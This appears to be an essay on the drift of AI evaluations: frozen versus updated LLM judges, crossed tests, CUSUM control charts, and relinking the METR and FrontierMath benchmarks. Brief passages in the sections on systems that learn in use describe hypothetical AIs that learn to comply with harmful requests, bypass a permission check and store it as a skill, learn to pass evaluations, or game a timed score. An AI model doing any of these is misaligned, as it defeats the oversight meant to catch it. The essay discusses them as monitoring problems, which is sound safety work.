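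Freezing the judge prevents all three kinds of change, but a frozen judge can go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on answers from today's models usually have trouble judging answers from later models, and less trouble with answers from earlier ones. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can come to agree less with the intended human standard because users submit different cases. Freezing a judge therefore keeps scores comparable but not necessarily accurate, so people still need to label a sample of current outputs every few months.

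### The crossed test

If a developer changes the system and the judge at the same time, readers can't tell from the published scores which one caused a change. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring saved versions of the system with different versions of the judge, and successive versions of the system with one fixed judge. A *crossed test* does both by having every judge score every set of outputs. In this invented example, the figures are the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful.

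| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 4% | 2% |
| New outputs | 8% | 4% |

The rate has doubled when either judge scores both years' outputs. The developer published 4 per cent in both years because it used the old judge on last year's outputs and the new judge on this year's.

It's tempting to ask how many points the system added and how many the judge took away. The answer depends on the order of subtraction. Let $r(S,J)$ be the harmful rate for system $S$ according to judge $J$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. If the system changes first and the judge second, the total change is

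$$[r(S_1,J_0)-r(S_0,J_0)] + [r(S_1,J_1)-r(S_1,J_0)] = (8-4)+(4-8) = 4-4.$$

If the judge changes first, it is

$$[r(S_0,J_1)-r(S_0,J_0)] + [r(S_1,J_1)-r(S_0,J_1)] = (2-4)+(4-2) = -2+2.$$

The system therefore added four points or two, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct. Some analysts average the two results, which gives three points here, but that is only a convention. Ratios avoid the problem here, since the system doubles the rate and the judge halves it in either order, but only because the new judge flags half as many outputs in both rows. The developer should publish all four figures.

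Real judges can disagree far more about a change. Guo ran a crossed test on the two steps of a review, writing a critique and turning it into a rating. Guo removed all scores from critiques written by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then asked each version to rate both sets with the paper in view. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the acceptance rate by 50 points when Opus 4.6 did the rating, but by 23 when Opus 5.5 did.

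After another model had rewritten both sets of critiques in neutral language, the newer ones also listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. The same model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 of the papers and rated 83 per cent of the newer ones and 87 per cent of the older ones as supported. The newer version may therefore be more thorough as well as harsher.

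Changing the judge can also change the measured difference between two systems. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tested AI agents in scenarios where a harmless request could lead to harm. With Opus 5 as the judge, the rate of harmful outcomes was 46.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of about 30 points. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the rates were 23.6 and 19.6 per cent, a gap of 4 points. Each judge gave the agent from its own company a lower rate than the other judge did, but the comparison covered only four agents and can't establish favouritism.

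A crossed test doesn't show which judge is right. In the invented example, the old judge may catch real harm that the new one misses, or it may flag harmless outputs. Suppose each set contains 5,000 outputs and the old judge flags everything the new one flags. The judges then disagree about 100 old outputs and 200 new ones, and people can read all 300. If most are harmful, the old judge was more accurate.

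The test also needs enough outputs. With 5,000 in each set, the rise has a standard error of about 0.5 points under the old judge and 0.3 under the new one, so the increase is clear under both. With 500, the standard errors are 1.5 and 1.1 points, and the new judge's rise from 2 to 4 per cent could be due to chance.

A developer who kept the old outputs and the old judge's verdicts on them can fill in three of the four cells at any time. The fourth cell needs the old judge's verdicts on the new outputs, which nobody can get once the provider has retired that judge. The new judge's verdicts alone would still show the doubling, but the developer couldn't check whether the old judge's verdicts showed it too. It is best to run the test before the switch, while both judges are available.

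### Checking a judge before and after the switch

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which a new judge can differ from the old one, because each needs a different response:

- *All the scores move up or down together.* The team can correct them using saved items, much as it would re-anchor human reviewers.
- *The order of the items changes.* No correction to the old scores can restore the order, because two items with the same old score may now have different ones. The team has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
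- *The scores bunch together.* One Mistral update gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific critique of each. The team shouldn't use such a judge for scoring.

One suggested check is to run about 200 judge calls on a varied set of saved items before switching judges. This can identify the type of problem but may understate its size. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the two models' scores fell on different sides of the threshold for 12.5 per cent of the saved proposals, but for 33 per cent of the full set. Correcting the scores reduced the figure for the full set only to 19 per cent.

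A judge can change even if its name stays the same, so the team should keep rescoring saved items after the switch. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turned this into a continuous check by mixing items with fixed human labels into the stream of new outputs that the judge scores. If the judge's scores for these items move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, using 200 labelled items and rescoring one of them for every five new outputs.

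Partway through the streams, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the system. That error was unlikely because a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm about falling quality. A stricter grading prompt was a better test because it made an unchanged system look worse. With that prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset.

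The labelled items have to come up often enough. With only 50 labelled items, one for every 20 new outputs, the method wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the monitor for the system had enough evidence for an alarm before the check on the judge did. The method also reports a changed judge whenever both alarms go off close together, even if the system has got worse, so the team still needs a crossed test after such a result.

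### Why a rolling window misses a steady loss

Even with a constant evaluator, a monitor needs a reference to compare its scores with. The average of the last few weeks is a simple choice, but it falls as the system degrades.

Suppose that quality falls by $d$ points a week, so that $q_t = q_0 - dt$ in week $t$. The previous week was better by $d$, the one before by $2d$, and so on. The average of the previous $w$ weeks is therefore

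$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} q_{t-i} = q_t + d\,\frac{1+2+\dots+w}{w} = q_t + \frac{d(w+1)}{2}.$$

The gap between this week's score and the reference is $d(w+1)/2$. It doesn't depend on $t$, so once the window is full, the gap stays the same however long the decline lasts. With a loss of 0.1 points a week and a window of eight weeks, the gap is 0.45 points. An alarm set at 1 point doesn't go off, even though the system loses 5.2 points in a year.

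A longer window lets the monitor catch slower declines, but sufficiently slow ones still go undetected. With a window of $w$ weeks, an alarm set at $A$ points does not go off if the weekly loss is below $2A/(w+1)$. The table shows this limit for an alarm set at 1 point.

| Window | Gap at a loss of 0.1 points a week | Yearly loss that can continue without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.25 points | up to 20.8 points |
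| 8 weeks | 0.45 points | up to 11.6 points |
| 26 weeks | 1.35 points | up to 3.9 points |
| 52 weeks | 2.65 points | up to 2.0 points |

Some monitors instead use a smoothed average, which moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards each new reading. The gap also stops growing in this case, settling at $d/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a loss of 0.1 points a week leads to a steady gap of 0.5 points.

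These figures don't account for noise. If weekly scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the eight-week monitor will go off in about 15 per cent of weeks during the decline, compared with 3 per cent when nothing is wrong. But it won't go off more often as the total loss grows, and each alarm will show a drop of only about a point. A team investigating one of these alarms could easily attribute it to a bad week.

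### Charts with a fixed target

Factories have long used control charts with a fixed target to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. The oldest type is the *Shewhart chart*, which the physicist Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. For a score that should not fall, let $\mu_0$ be the target and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The usual lower limit is three standard deviations below the target, so the chart gives an alarm when

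$$x_t < \mu_0 - 3\sigma.$$

The chart judges each reading separately and forgets it afterwards, so several slightly low readings in a row have no effect. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds them up:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

Each week, the chart adds the shortfall from the target, minus a small allowance $k$, to a running sum $S_t$. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up. The sum can't go below zero, so good weeks long ago don't offset a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, which the software maker JMP calls the decision interval. A common choice for $k$ is half the shift the team wants to detect.

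Suppose the noise is 0.5 points, roughly what a weekly sample of 3,600 answers gives when 90 per cent of them pass. Reasonable settings are $k = 0.25$ and $h = 2.5$. If quality falls by 0.1 points a week and the readings contain no noise, the sum stays at zero for two weeks. It then reaches 0.45 in week 5, 2.45 in week 9 and 3.2 in week 10, when the alarm goes off. The readings don't drop below the Shewhart limit, 1.5 points below the target, until week 16.

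Noise narrows this difference, because a reading can fall below the Shewhart limit early by chance. With noise of 0.5 points, the CUSUM chart gives an alarm in about week 9 on average and the Shewhart chart in week 11. The CUSUM chart is also more dependable, giving an alarm by week 12 in about 98 per cent of cases, compared with about two-thirds for the Shewhart chart.

Statisticians compare such charts by their *average run length*, which the software maker SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the chart gives an alarm. The run length should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. A Shewhart chart with both an upper and a lower limit gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. The table below is for charts that detect only declines, so false alarms are about half as frequent.

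| Sudden, lasting drop | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 weeks | about 930 weeks |
| 0.25 points | 161 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 0.5 points | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1.0 points | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 1.5 points | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects small drops much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. A team can use both charts, because they take very little computation once the team has the scores. Most published tables assume a sudden drop like this, but the free software that Knoth (2024) documents in *Statistical Process Control* also calculates run lengths for a steady drift.

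If false alarms for one behaviour come every 930 weeks on average, a team that tracks 20 independent behaviours can expect one about every 46 weeks. The time between false alarms also varies widely. For a CUSUM chart with an average of about 370 readings between false alarms, SigmaXL gives a median of 255, so half of the false alarms come sooner than that.

The averages also hold only if the target is correct. If the team estimates the target from only eight weeks of readings, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18 points. A target that is too high by that amount makes an unchanged system look worse every week, and the CUSUM chart adds up the differences. False alarms then come about every 76 weeks instead of every 930. If the target is too low, the chart takes longer to detect a real decline. The target therefore needs a larger sample than usual, like the anchor in a release test.

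The team has to keep the target fixed after measuring it. If the team resets the target every few months to match recent scores, the chart has the same weakness as a rolling window. The team should also estimate the noise by scoring fresh samples from an unchanged system, because a slow decline in the readings would inflate the estimate and widen the chart's limits.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new reading is a poor substitute for these charts, because the false alarms add up. When Li did this with scores from an unchanged judge, a test at the 5 per cent level gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams on the first dataset. A relative of the CUSUM chart, set to allow few false alarms, gave one in only 8 per cent of streams but detected the more lenient Gemini judge equally rarely. Li's own method limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm during a stream, to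 10 per cent in these experiments. A CUSUM chart has no such limit and will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

### When a moving reference is right

A fixed target only makes sense for something that ought to stay the same. The number of conversations a chatbot handles in a day, by contrast, may fall every summer when schools close and grow from year to year as the product gains users. An operator who wants to notice an outage should compare today's traffic with recent days or the same week last year. The moving reference removes changes that nobody needs to act on, but a sudden fault still stands out.

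Seasonal traffic can also change a quality score when the system hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of homework questions and 5 per cent of medical ones. If medical questions rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the traffic in winter, the overall rate goes from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. A moving reference would hide this change after a few weeks, but it would hide a real decline too. A better method is to measure the two types of question separately and combine the rates using the original proportions. The combined rate then stays at 1.4 per cent unless the answers get worse. The operator should also report the 2.2 per cent, because that is the rate users experience.

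Comparing quality with the same week last year is a reasonable extra check, since it removes seasonal effects and shows a full year's loss. But the reference still moves, so if quality falls by 5 points in one year and stays there, the comparison will show no loss by the end of the next year.

### Systems that learn in use

So far, the monitored system has changed only when a new version was released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights kept changing as people used it. In its example, a coding assistant sometimes refuses a request, and the user explains that they are a security professional. Since most such users are telling the truth, the assistant gradually learns to give in when someone objects. After six months, it may refuse far fewer harmful requests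 than when the evaluators tested it, even though no one has released a new version.

The example is hypothetical, and in January 2026 the article described this kind of learning as still some way off for the leading models. Its definition excludes chatbots that only remember earlier conversations or look things up, since their weights stay the same and someone can delete the stored text. Gong and colleagues also include stored memories, skills and tools. An agent might find a way around a permission check, save it as a reusable skill and apply it to later tasks. If a developer then trains another model on records of those tasks, deleting the skill won't remove what that model has learned. The broader definition is more useful for a monitor because stored skills can change an agent's behaviour as much as new weights can.

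Without releases, the team has to choose its own test dates. When the system passes its full evaluation, the team can save a dated snapshot of it, including its memories and tools, as the fixed reference point. Every week, the team copies the current system, runs the frozen test on the copy and then deletes the copy. Testing the live system would let it learn from the test, and the Oxford Martin article warns that it might learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safe.

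The team can then plot the weekly results on a CUSUM chart and set a limit on total drift from the approved snapshot. The article calls this limit a drift bound and proposes re-evaluating a system automatically whenever it exceeds the bound. It also proposes detailed logs of what the system has learned, which would help the team find the cause of a change when there is no list of changes. By the article's own account, none of its proposals is fully developed.

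As a control, Gong and colleagues also run a second copy from the same starting point with learning switched off. Suppose both copies begin with a harmful rate of 2 per cent. After three months on similar traffic, the same fixed judge scores the frozen copy at 3 per cent and the learning copy at 5 per cent. The frozen copy hasn't changed, so its one-point rise must come from a change in what users ask. The learning copy rose by two points more, and that difference is the effect of learning. Comparing the learning copy only with its own earlier score would attribute all three points to learning.

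Frequent tests have to use few resources, and such a test can mislead if it also decides which changes the system keeps. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this with a constructed case in which an agent is scored on how many tasks it solves within a time limit and accepts only changes that raise this score. Over many updates, the score rises from 0 to $k$, while the number of tasks the agent could solve with unlimited time falls from $2k$ to $k$ (for $k = 100$, from 200 to 100).

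This is a mathematical possibility, not a measurement of any real system. The paper recommends keeping the quick test for routine updates and occasionally running a much larger one. It does not establish how fast the hidden loss can grow if the agent adapts to the larger tests' schedule, so running them at irregular intervals seems wise.

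## Replacing a baseline without losing the record

A team that keeps a fixed baseline for years will eventually have good reason to replace it. The test items may leak, or scores may reach the maximum. Some people also object to fixed baselines in principle.

### Objections to fixed baselines

One objection is that any past date is arbitrary, and that it may be impossible to restore the conditions on that date or even reconstruct them. Ecologists have long argued about this. Some use the term *novel ecosystems* for places that introduced species, farming or a warmer climate have altered so much that the earlier mix of species can't realistically return. These ecologists would rather manage such places for the benefits still available, such as clean water or shelter for wildlife. Critics reply that it is hard to prove restoration is impossible, and that the label gives governments an excuse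 to stop trying.

Much of this dispute is about targets, but a reference point doesn't have to be a target. A manager who accepts that a wetland will never regain all the fish species it had in 1900 can still record how many it has lost since then. Hardly anyone wants to go back to the first version of a piece of software, and comparing later versions with it only measures change. The reference date is still a choice, so a team should pick one with good records and, if in doubt, report changes since two dates. Readers need both figures if, for example, a model has lost six points since 2023 but none since 2024.

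People's needs may also have risen. Suppose a hospital used a chatbot to draft letters and accepted errors in up to 4 per cent of them. It now wants the chatbot to answer patients' questions and will accept only 1 per cent. If the error rate has fallen from 4 to 3 per cent, the chatbot has improved but is no longer good enough. The hospital is right to tighten its limit, but if it reports only a pass followed by a fail, the improvement will look like a decline.

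A third difficulty is that words change meaning. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this has happened to "safety". Safety engineers commonly define it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word has since expanded "horizontally" to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence, and "vertically" to milder harm, for example to people's mental wellbeing. They attribute this partly to the technology, which can cause harms that older machines could not. They see benefits and drawbacks and don't say whether the expansion is progress overall.

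A wider definition of "safe" may well be better, but the word may then mean different things in reports published five years apart. A developer can keep results comparable by labelling each harmful answer with the type of harm. Suppose 3 per cent of answers were harmful under the 2024 definition. In 2026, the developer also counts answers that encourage emotional dependence, and the total comes to 5 per cent. If the types of harm on the 2024 list account for only 2 points of that, the model has improved under the 2024 definition, even though the total has risen.

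### When the world moves away from the test

A fixed test can also stop matching what people use it for. Static analysers, for example, look for security flaws in source code without running it, and their users expect a version installed today to work on code written later. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) checked this by running seven fixed set-ups of three analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 2016 to 2025. Half the snapshots had a known vulnerability, and the other half had the vulnerability repaired.

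Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines two others. *Precision* $P$ is the share of flagged snapshots that really are vulnerable, and *recall* $R$ is the share of vulnerable snapshots that the analyser flags. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The 2024 release of the analyser CodeQL had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.13, which gives an F1 of 0.21.

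Tang and colleagues then compared each year's code with later code from the same projects. For this release, F1 was 0.03 lower on average when the code was one year newer and 0.16 lower when it was nine years newer. The decline was uneven (0.14 at five years but 0.04 at six), and the nine-year figure comes from a single pair of years and 12 projects. Two releases of another analyser, Infer, scored higher on the newer code at every gap in years, so there is no general rate at which a fixed detector goes out of date.

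These figures also provide little evidence about ageing after release, because most of the code was older than the analyser. The F1 score is a poor guide here too. CodeQL flagged 13 per cent of the vulnerable snapshots and 13 per cent of the repaired ones, so it told them apart no better than chance. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, higher than any analyser in the study. CodeQL probably scored lower on newer code mainly because it raised fewer alarms.

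Still, the study shows how a team can look for a mismatch by keeping one side fixed and changing the other. Once a year, the team could write 200 new items from current use and give them to a frozen model. If the model scores 80 on the original items and 70 on the new ones, current use is now harder for it than the original test, which gives the team a reason to add a new test.

Li and colleagues write that AI developers have no established norms for when to retire, revise or supplement a benchmark, whereas software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices. One developer they interviewed didn't know whether anyone was using the benchmark in question, and so couldn't warn users about a change.

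### Conditions for a justified change

A change of baseline is easier to trust if the team meets four conditions:

- It writes down the reason before anyone sees results on the new test.
- A named person approves the change, preferably someone who gains nothing from the next release.
- It keeps the old series, under its own name and with its data.
- It publishes both measures for a time, perhaps for the next three releases.

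The order of events in the first condition matters because there is usually more than one defensible way to revise a test. Suppose a team has five possible revisions, and each moves its model's score up or down by about a point at random. If the team looks at all five results and picks the most favourable, the score rises by about 1.2 points on average, even though the model hasn't improved.

The current model's failure is not, on its own, a good reason to replace a baseline. If the failure leads the team to discover that some items have wrong answers, the team should correct them and rescore the older models, which faced the same faulty items. When an AI system helps to revise its own evaluator, Gong and colleagues want developers to track those revisions as part of the system. Approval for the revisions then has to come from outside the system.

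### Linking, step by step

Publishing two series side by side doesn't yet allow anyone to compare a score from the old test with one from the new. That takes *linking*. The team first runs both tests on the same frozen systems, under the same settings. These are invented results for five stored models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
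| New test | 41 | 46 | 50 | 53 | 60 |

Next, the team estimates the conversion. The straight line that fits these scores best is

$$\text{new} = 50 + 0.9\,(\text{old} - 70),$$

so an old pass mark of 75 becomes 54.5 on the new test.

Finally, the team reports the conversion's error. The models' scores fall about 1.1 points from the line, and with only five models, the 95 per cent interval for the converted pass mark is ±1.9 points. For a single further model's converted score, it is ±3.9 points, because some models suit one test better than the other. Adding models to the link would narrow the pass mark's interval towards zero, but the interval for a single model would stay above ±2 points. The line also holds only between 60 and 80 on the old test, the range the stored models cover. If the new test leaves out a subject, such as drug doses, no conversion can show how later models do on it.

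School examiners test different pupils each year, so they repeat some questions, called *anchor items*, from one year's paper to the next. If this year's pupils average 60 on the paper and last year's averaged 65, but both groups average 70 on the anchor items, this year's paper was probably harder and the pupils are about as good as before.

### Why long chains go wrong

A team that replaces its test five times may link each test only to the one before. If each link has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, a score converted all the way back has an error of

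$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 5 points. A direct link between the newest test and the first would have an error of only 1 point, so it is better if the team can make one. When current models all score 100 on the first test and early models score 0 on the newest, the team can't make a direct link and has to use the chain. In that case, fewer, longer links are better.

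Errors in a chained price index can all go in the same direction. Suppose people buy ten packets of tea and ten of coffee a week, at £10 a packet. One week, coffee is on offer at £8 and they buy 20 packets of it. The next week, the price and purchases return to normal.

A statistician who always uses the previous week's purchases as the basket would make two links. The basket of the first week cost £200 and costs £180 during the offer, so the index falls to 0.90. The basket of the second week, with its 20 packets of coffee, cost £260 during the offer and costs £300 afterwards, so the index rises by a factor of 1.154. Together, the links give

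$$0.90 \times 1.154 = 1.038.$$

The index has risen 3.8 per cent although every price is back where it began. After five such offers, it has risen 21 per cent. Each link is a correct calculation, but people stock up when coffee is cheap, so the return to the normal price always gets more weight than the discount did. Economists call this *chain drift*. Comparing the last week directly with the first gives the right answer of no change. But a basket from decades ago would include goods that nobody sells any more, so statisticians can't avoid links altogether.

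AI tests can drift in much the same way. Suppose some items on an old test have leaked by the time a team links it to a new one, and the models used for the link score 2 points too high on the old test as a result. Every later model's converted score will then be 2 points too high on the old scale. If this happens at all five links, the error adds up to 10 points. Linking the tests with stored models from before the leak prevents this, which is another reason to keep those models.

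### METR's change of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, had to replace a baseline in January 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR describes removing 15 of its 170 tasks, revising 53 and adding 73, for a total of 228. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect. The main purpose was to have more tasks that take people eight hours or longer, because few of the existing tasks were still difficult for the best models. The new set has 31 of these long tasks, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

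METR ran three models on each set of tasks with each kind of software to separate the effects of the two changes, a crossed test like the one described for judges. The table gives the time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
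| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new software made little difference on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with Vivaria. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the new tasks and from chance.

It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR's comparison includes these models with both an old and a new estimate:

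| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor converts the old series into the new, because the estimates for early models went down and those for recent models went up. For the five recent models, the new estimate is on average about 1.23 times the old. Claude Opus 4.1 had only an old estimate, of 114 minutes. Multiplying that by 1.23 gives 140 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 90 to 220. This conversion is very imprecise, and rerunning the model directly is much better while it still exists.

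The shift also made progress look faster. Since 2024, the time horizon doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones, which is about tenfold and seventeenfold growth a year. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks their mix of difficulty is probably slightly different. It considers the better suite worth this drawback. People base forecasts on such rates. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* cited tenfold growth as a sign that general human-level AI may be only a few years away.

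METR has no growth rate since 2019 based only on the new tasks, because it "stitched" the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series. The combined series gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. But if the new tasks would have lowered those three estimates, as they lowered GPT-4's, the trend on the new tasks is steeper than the stitched one.

### The correction of March 2026

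On 3 March, about five weeks after releasing the new series, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability $p$ of completing a task that takes a human the time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the fitted curves too shallow. For the strongest models, which fail few of the available tasks, a shallower curve reaches $p = 0.5$ at a larger $t$. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier models' horizons less.

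This was a correction of the analysis, so METR could refit the curves to its stored results without running any model again. But figures that others had already copied can mislead. Suppose someone recorded 300 minutes for a model in January, and the corrected value is 240. If its successor gets 280 minutes in April, the successor's score will look like a decline from the copied figure, although it is a gain of 40 minutes. A copied score therefore needs the date and version of the analysis.

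Other choices that METR could defend would have moved the results even more. Using different types of curve lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. Using only METR's private tasks would have lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7. METR reports these alternatives and thinks the estimates usually stay within its wide margins of error. A developer free to choose among the methods after seeing the results could hide a sizeable decline.

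METR meets most of the conditions for a justified change. Its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes both series and a dated list of changes. METR also warns there that values above 16 hours are unreliable. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new suite was already nearly saturated, so it will need replacing too. METR would do well to link the next suite to the current one while some models still fail a fair share of the current tasks.

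### FrontierMath's corrected problems

The research institute Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, with a corrected version because many of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow after human checks. Epoch AI thus gave its reason before it published any corrected results. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. The old version remains available.

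The errors affect earlier conclusions as well as scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5, given up to 32 attempts at each problem in the three easier tiers, solved 46 per cent at least once. Epoch AI then ran it another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, without success. A model can't get credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so these failures are weaker evidence of a limit to what the model could do than they first seemed.

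*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch AI found in the hardest tier in January. How much Epoch AI reran depended on the error. One problem had an error only in the grading, so it regraded the stored answers. The other had an error in the question, so it reran that problem, but only on models that had scored over 10 per cent. Weaker models had no chance to gain the point, but this probably made little difference, since only two of the stronger models solved the corrected problem.

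After the June revision, Epoch AI reran "a selection of notable models", according to its posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Models outside the selection have only an old score, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 per cent on the hardest tier, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference between that score and another model's result on the corrected set isn't a reliable measure of progress.

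The unchanged problems could restore part of the comparison by serving as anchor items, as in a school examination. The figures for June imply that 203 of the original 350 problems needed no correction, including 31 of the 50 in the hardest tier. Where Epoch AI has stored a retired model's answers, it can score that model on the unchanged problems alone and compare the result with a new model's score on the same problems. In the hardest tier, each problem would be worth about 3 percentage points, so only large differences would be meaningful.
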